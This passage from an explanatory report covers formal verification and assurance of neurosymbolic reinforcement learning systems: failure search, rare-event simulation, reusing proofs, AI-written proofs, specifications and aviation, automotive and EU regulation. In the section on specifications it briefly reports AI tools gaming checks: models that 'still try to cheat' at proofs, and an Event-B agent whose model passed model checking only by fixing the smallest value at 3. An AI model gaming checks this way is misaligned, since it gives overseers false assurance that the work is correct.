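where p(xₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ, given what came before. If a car could hit a pedestrian who sprints into the road (one chance in 100 million) or one who steps out normally while the detector misses two frames (one in 100,000), the search should favour the second. The engineers then have a plausible failure to fix. The Go attacks came from a similar search, except that the adversary's moves did not have to be likely.

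A search for failures can produce an example but not a failure rate, and it may find nothing because it looked in the wrong places. It also needs a formal definition of failure, so a mistake in the specification can mislead the tester as easily as the prover. *Automatic Generation of Test-cases of Increasing Complexity for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Karimi and Duggirala, 2022) addresses part of this problem by comparing test cases according to which behaviours would pass them. One case is harder than another if the behaviours that pass it are only a subset of those that pass the other.

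*Rare-event simulation* estimates the rate. One version, importance sampling, makes dangerous events common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If q is the probability with which the simulator draws a run x, and p the probability of that run in the environment model, the estimate from N runs is

(1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

Suppose a crash requires three independent faults, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The crash rate is then one in a billion, so ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to produce one crash. If the simulator raises each fault's probability to a half, about one run in eight crashes, and each crash is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion, to correct for the change. Multiplying that weight by one in eight gives the correct rate, and an estimate from a thousand runs would usually be within about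 16 per cent of it.

This saves a huge amount of computation, but the result depends more on the model being accurate. If heavy rain causes all three faults, the second and third may each have a 50% chance of occurring once the first has. The true rate is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one crash in 4,000 runs, which is 250,000 times the estimate. More simulation would not reveal the error, because every run uses the same wrong assumption. Engineers would have to notice on real roads that the faults occur together.

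### From the simulator to the machine

To measure directly whether a proof holds after deployment, researchers could run the same verified or shielded agent in simulation and on hardware and compare how often it violates its specification. The main experiments with such agents don't include this comparison. Bastani and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues, and Han and colleagues tested their policies in simulated tasks. Adami and colleagues ran behaviour trees on real robot arms, but people had checked those trees by hand, so the results don't show whether a formal guarantee holds outside the simulator.

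Engineers could find out faster by testing the environment model itself than by counting crashes. Zheng and colleagues include such tests under conformance-based testing. Before each action, for instance, REVEL's guard computes the set of all states that could follow. After the action, software can check whether the actual next state was in that set. A car that decides every half-second would provide 7,200 checks per hour, most of them during ordinary driving. A single state outside the set would show that the worst-case model is wrong. A long record without exceptions is weaker evidence than 3/n implies, because successive moments resemble each other and the record may not include icy roads.

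### Reusing a proof after retraining

A proof about a shield still holds after the network is retrained because it doesn't depend on the network. When a proof does cover the network, engineers can sometimes reuse part of it after retraining.

One way is to use the margin by which the old policy passed. The crosswind car stays on the road if |u + 2x − y| < 1.25, where u is the network's output. Suppose the old network never exceeds 1.20, and a verifier shows that the compressed network's output u′ differs from u by at most 0.03 for every input. Then

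|u′ + 2x − y| ≤ |u + 2x − y| + |u′ − u| ≤ 1.23

and the old proof carries over. If the outputs can differ by 0.06, the bound is 1.26 and the engineers need a new proof, although the compressed network may be perfectly safe. Comparing two networks on the same input is one of the properties that version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB language can express.

A verifier can also save its intermediate results. For example, the old proof may have shown that the final action is safe whenever the third layer's outputs lie in a certain box. If engineers retrain only the first three layers, the verifier only has to show that the third layer's outputs still lie in that box. A branch-and-bound verifier can start from the splits in the old proof and recompute only the bounds. Both methods save time when the new network resembles the old one, as it usually does after compression. Further reinforcement learning may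 change the policy much more, and the agent may then visit states that the old proof didn't cover.

None of this helps if nobody notices that the network has changed, which is the purpose of Vehicle's stored hash.

### Proofs written by AI systems

People used to write most of the proof for an ordinary program by hand, but the effort required fell sharply in 2026. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step mechanically, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude produced a 13-million-line proof of that theorem, the first complete one checked by computer, in 11 days and largely on its own.

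Google DeepMind applied the same approach to the cryptographic code behind the messaging app Signal. Its researchers, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), say that the work took four weeks, while similar projects had taken expert teams years. AI agents wrote over six million lines of Lean about the compiled program. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents flagged one per cent of the codebase for people to review. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved the copy insecure both times. This is good evidence that the specification was not so weak that any code would satisfy it.

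The proof still depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*, and it assumes that the low-level cryptographic components work. A person could realistically review 26,000 lines, but not six million.

Proofs have also become cheaper. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust, though the cost varies widely and the models still try to cheat. If a shield's code were no harder to verify, a proof for a thousand lines would cost a few thousand dollars. Cheap proofs could also help with planners, monitors, unit conversions and network verifiers, since these are programs too.

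Network weights are harder to handle this way. A proof about a loop in a program usually relies on an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass, so a few lines can cover any number of passes. Nobody knows comparable facts about most trained weights, so verifiers split the problem into cases instead. Keles reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, the proof language formerly called Coq, for a single verification project. At one line per case, a billion lines would cover the worst case for a network with 30 undecided ReLUs, but a network with 40 would require a trillion. Network verifiers already split and check cases automatically, so human labour was never the main obstacle.

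AI systems may help indirectly, by finding better bounds or writing the code of verifiers such as Vibecheck.

### Whether the difficulty has moved to specifications

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that supports them. Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs in open-source programs. When it wrote informal proofs of correctness, it found 8 bugs if it had to guess the rule the code should obey, and all 21 if the researchers supplied the rule. When it reviewed the code without writing proofs, supplying the rule raised the number found from 11 to 20. Some of the gain probably arose because the rule indicated where to look, and the proofs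 were not machine-checked. But the model was evidently better at reasoning about the code than at inferring its purpose.

AI systems are also unreliable when they write the formal statements themselves. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed Lean's checks 89.5 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5 per cent of the time. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to model an algorithm for finding the smallest value in a list. The tool's model passed model checking only because it had fixed the smallest value at 3. The paper's own system combines model checking with theorem proving, and 97.9 per cent of its proof obligations succeeded across 27 systems, but it still takes the written requirements as given.

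Some specifications are easy to obtain. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude turn existing software tests into specifications, then prove that 239 entry points in 123 libraries don't crash under stated conditions. Nearly every program should avoid crashing, so Claude needed to know little about each library's purpose. Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement, and Anthropic could compare its version with one mathematicians had already written.

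Neural networks are still hard to verify, even when the property needs almost no specification. The best verifiers leave many robustness properties undecided, even for small transformers. An engineer who wants to verify a camera-driven policy faces both a hard computation and a missing specification. For a small shield or a junction controller, the difficulty lies much more in the specification. The proof may take very little computation, but someone still has to decide what "on the right" means. Karimi and Duggirala proposed 30 degrees, and an AI system could propose it as easily, but a court might disagree.

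Keles wants people to name the properties they proved and what they had to trust, instead of calling software "formally verified." Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program. For the junction controller, an accurate label might read, "No car enters while these formulas require it to stop, provided that every driver signals correctly and nobody reverses." A buyer could then ask what happens when four cars arrive at once.

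## What industries deploy and what evidence their regulators ask for

Acharya and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neurosymbolic models were spreading across industries. One can test this by looking for systems that people rely on in everyday work, in which a neural network and an explicit symbolic component make decisions together and reinforcement learning trains the policy. Very few published systems come close to meeting these criteria, although companies may use such agents without describing them publicly.

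### Systems in use and systems under study

**Energy and process control.** The closest match to neurosymbolic reinforcement learning here is probably the program that controls cooling in Google's data centres, which Google and DeepMind described in 2018. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use. The program picks the most efficient settings that satisfy a list of safety constraints, and the local control system checks those settings again before applying them. Luo et al. (2022) later tested a reinforcement learning controller from the same line of work at two other commercial sites, where it cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one and 13 per cent at the other. A list of constraints is a very simple symbolic component, so the data centre program is neurosymbolic only in a broad sense. Its safety also depends on run-time checks rather than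 a proof about the networks.

**Manufacturing and robotics.** Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes a research project with two case studies: inspecting welds at a small manufacturer and rebalancing an assembly line at General Motors. In the weld study, neural networks find defects in images. A knowledge graph, which stores engineering rules as a web of linked facts, then traces each defect to a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast. A person decides whether to change the setting. The project is neurosymbolic, but the description does not mention reinforcement learning. Adami and colleagues' work on robot arms is also at the research stage, and their model learned from examples instead of trial and error.

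**Aviation.** AI already supports many airline operations but still faces certification obstacles in safety-critical roles, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options while the pilot decides. The aid is a demonstration, one of ten finalists in a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) competition, and nothing in the report suggests that it uses reinforcement learning. The performance standard for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, published in 2020, uses the original tables of scores instead of the neural networks trained to compress them.

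**Health and finance.** The sepsis policy that Gross verified runs on a benchmark built from old patient records, not in a hospital, and the stock-trading agent in the COOL-MC experiments is also a benchmark. PYMNTS's *Neurosymbolic AI Aims to Make AI Safe for the C-Suite* mentions commercial experimentation but names no deployed system. Most existing neurosymbolic products are not reinforcement learning systems. For example, Amazon Web Services sells a service that checks a language model's answers against logical rules derived from a customer's written policies. Developers may have used reinforcement learning to train the language model, but the rules played no part in that training, and the service does not learn to act.

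There seems to be no public account of a neurosymbolic reinforcement learning agent in routine use in road vehicles or logistics. Self-driving car makers publish too little about their planners for outsiders to classify them.

Only one borderline example therefore supports the claim that neurosymbolic reinforcement learning is widely deployed. Neurosymbolic AI in general has more deployed examples, which may explain the claim, since a survey can easily include systems that combine learning and rules regardless of how they learned.

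### DARPA's programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded one of the most direct attempts to build such systems with evidence of their safety. Its 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, cites REVEL as one reason for confidence in the approach. According to the call, an earlier programme had produced run-time monitors and recovery strategies that kept machines safe. DARPA was not satisfied with guarding an ordinary network this way because, if the network often fails in new situations, the backup takes over so often that the machine can't complete its mission.

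The test task is military reconnaissance in a crowded city. A person marks an area, and an autonomous vehicle such as a drone explores it on its own and builds a picture of who and what is there. The 48-month plan has three phases. In the first, teams test the parts separately in simulation. The test of safe manoeuvring assumes perfect perception, which leaves out the grounding problem, and in the perception tests a person guides the manoeuvres. Teams combine the parts in the second phase and move to live exercises in the third.

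DARPA divides the work among four groups. One develops the algorithms, one the assurance methods and one the vehicle, while the fourth is a red team that tries to disprove the others' claims. The assurance group has to identify an "assured region" of situations in which the system provably meets its specification, and make it cover as many of the mission's expected situations as possible. Outside that region, the group has to estimate the risk. Unlike a general claim of safety, this would show operators where the proof stops applying.

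The two main numerical targets are less informative. DARPA wants a tenfold improvement over current systems on measures such as the completeness and accuracy of the picture. It expected current technology to recognise about 60 per cent of objects correctly, and that percentage cannot rise tenfold. The target makes sense only if it applies to errors, which would have to fall from 40 to 4 per cent, or to quantities such as time.

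The other target is a performance loss below 5 per cent when the red team changes the scene, for example by altering how people and vehicles move. Suppose a drone completes 95 of 100 missions in familiar scenes and 91 of 100 in altered ones. Its performance has fallen by about 4.2 per cent, which meets the target even if all four additional failures are collisions.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the programme's selected teams in September. DARPA does not appear to have published an evaluation of the whole programme against its targets, so the programme is evidence of interest in the approach but not yet of its success.

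### What aviation authorities and standards bodies expect

EASA has described the evidence it wants in more detail than most regulators have. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks applicants to define the AI system's purpose and the conditions in which it may operate. They then need evidence that it works in those conditions, including rare and abnormal ones. This evidence comes from verification and validation, robustness tests, controls on the training data, and monitoring for declining performance after deployment. The effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

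The paper does not mention formal proof, but in 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of how formal methods could provide evidence about a learned component. EASA therefore seems willing to consider proofs but does not require them.

Until recently, EASA's guidance covered neither reinforcement learning nor symbolic AI, so neurosymbolic reinforcement learning agents fell outside it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper that adds both, along with systems that operate with little or no human supervision. Comments closed in August. The Concept Paper is non-binding technical guidance. The binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AVweb reports that a second proposal will adapt them to individual areas of aviation.

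Manufacturers usually show compliance by following an industry standard. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing one for machine learning, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026) says the drafters want authorities to recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) set a publication target of the third quarter of 2026, but a EUROCAE list of deliverables shows the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December.

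The standard's first issue will probably exclude neurosymbolic reinforcement learning agents. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes it as covering only supervised learning that ends before deployment, with reinforcement learning left to a second issue. The draft also applies only up to development assurance level C. These levels rise from E to A, the strictest, according to how serious the effects of a failure could be.

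On a large passenger aircraft, software whose failure could be catastrophic needs level A, where the draft would not allow machine learning. On many small aircraft, the same failure may require only level C, according to EUROCAE. The draft could therefore allow machine learning in some small-aircraft software whose failure could be catastrophic.

The draft's ceiling also restricts machine learning to the systems that are most practical to test, so it excludes those where proof would add the most. For large aircraft, certification guidance allows a "major" failure, the kind associated with level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, demonstrating the first rate takes 300,000 failure-free hours and the second takes 3 billion.

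SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based and treat safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Their presentation does not mention formal proof, but aviation already lets developers of ordinary software replace some tests with formal analysis, under a supplement known as ED-216 or DO-333. The draft treats a deployed network as software, which may make it easier to extend this practice to networks, but the supplement was written for programs whose code people can trace back to requirements.

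The restriction to supervised learning may still allow some models derived from reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks are trained by supervised learning to copy a table, and VIPER's decision tree is trained the same way to copy a network's actions. A manufacturer could argue that the tree falls within the first issue even though the network it copies learned by trial and error. An authority might reply that the manufacturer must also justify the network's behaviour, because the network determined the training data.

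### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in the safety-related functions of road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog usually falls under ISO 21448.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer sets safety requirements for the AI system, shows that its data are suitable, tests the system and monitors its performance on the road. The manufacturer then combines the evidence in an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the system is safe enough. The argument can include a formal proof but does not have to. Similarly, for ordinary software, the older ISO 26262 recommends but does not require formal verification at its two highest integrity levels.

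The EU AI Act is a law, unlike the standards. It requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. The act does not mention formal proof, and a proof about a model would not replace these tests.

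A 2026 amendment postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from December 2027 to uses that the act itself lists, such as credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes rules for these sectors. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is part of that process.

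None of these four sets of rules requires a formal proof of a learned component. A developer can offer one, but then has to explain how it supports a claim about the whole system.

### An assurance argument for a collision-avoidance network

The ACAS Xu networks are a good example because researchers have published many proofs about them. No authority is known to have approved them for flight, so the argument below is an illustration. Its overall claim is that an unmanned aircraft avoids collisions acceptably often when it follows the networks' advisories.

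| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Each network gives a permitted advisory in the specified encounters | Proof |
| The specified encounters include the dangerous ones | Expert review and simulation |
| Successive advisories keep the aircraft apart | Simulation, with some closed-loop proofs |
| The installed software behaves like the verified network | Tests, with a bound on rounding errors |
| The sensors are accurate enough | Flight tests and monitoring |
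| The aircraft carries out each advisory in time | Flight tests and monitoring |
| Other aircraft move as the model predicts | Assumption, partly checked by monitoring |

The first claim has the strongest evidence, but it isn't true as written, because verifiers found counterexamples for about a quarter of the benchmark's combinations of network and property. Engineers would have to examine each counterexample to determine whether it is a real fault or comes from a property that was never meant to hold for that network. A simulation could show whether a given fault leads to a collision, but the engineers could no longer claim that the network always obeys the property.

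One remedy, which Damour and co-authors proposed for ACAS Xu in 2021, is to keep the relevant part of the original table and use it instead of the networks wherever the proof fails. This hybrid takes more memory than the networks alone, so it compresses the table less, but it fixes the faulty regions without retraining. It also requires a proof that the system switches to the table in all of those regions.

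The sensor claim determines what the first proof has to cover. Suppose the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, approaching, and between 500 and 2,000 metres away. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 50 metres, an aircraft at 500 metres may appear at 450, and one at 2,000 may appear at 2,050. The proof therefore has to cover reported distances from 450 to 2,050 metres, not just the 500 to 2,000 metres in the requirement.

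Flight tests can only show that errors above 50 metres are rare. If such errors occur in one encounter in 10,000, the proof does not cover those encounters. The network may still behave correctly in most of them, but engineers need other evidence to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000.

The third claim must be checked over the whole encounter, because the system switches between networks as the situation changes. The last claim is the hardest to support, because another pilot may turn unexpectedly, and two aircraft that both carry avoidance systems may choose conflicting manoeuvres. EUROCAE lists a separate 2020 standard for making different collision-avoidance systems work together, and its working group is preparing guidance on checking such systems across many kinds of encounter. A monitor can detect that another aircraft is not moving as predicted, but this helps only if enough time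 remains to respond.

Even if the proofs succeeded for every network, they would fully cover only one of the seven claims. But engineers would no longer have to test for forbidden advisories and could use their simulation time to check the sequences of decisions that the proofs don't cover.

### Whether regulators should demand proof

Supporters of mandatory proof can point out that it is now quick for some components, such as the ACAS Xu networks. Testing is a poor substitute because it can miss rare faults, as it did with the decision tree for simplified Pong. If a manufacturer can run such a proof in an afternoon, skipping it for a safety-critical function is hard to justify.

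Whether a tool exists depends partly on the design the manufacturer chooses. Suppose a small pedestrian detector misses 20 of every 10,000 pedestrians and a large one misses 5, but verifiers can prove robustness only for the small one. A rule that required a robustness proof for every detector would push the manufacturer towards the small network, which misses 15 more pedestrians in every 10,000. But if the rule required proofs only for networks that tools can handle, a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by choosing a network too large to verify.

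A general requirement would also encourage manufacturers to prove narrow properties. Manginas and colleagues could prove robustness for nearly all their driving images under the smallest pixel changes they tried, but for none under the largest. A manufacturer that only had to submit "a robustness proof" would choose the smallest changes, and the proof would cover hardly any real disturbances. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify the property, the input range and the disturbance size. That is feasible for an aircraft described by distances and angles, but much harder for camera images.

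Zheng and colleagues suggest an approach that avoids some of these problems. They accept that formal verification scales poorly to large models, so they want to concentrate it on components and interfaces whose correct behaviour people can specify. A regulator could then require a proof that the car brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, and test evidence for the detector. The manufacturer could use the large network and keep the proof about braking. This seems better than a rule for whole models, although most of the uncertainty lies in the detector, which would still depend on testing.

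Regulators would also need to decide which verifiers to trust, since some have reported false proofs. They could apply EASA's existing principle for AI-based tools, under which an organisation may not need to qualify a tool (show that it is reliable enough for its purpose) if someone fully and independently checks its output. Otherwise, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This principle would favour network verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check.
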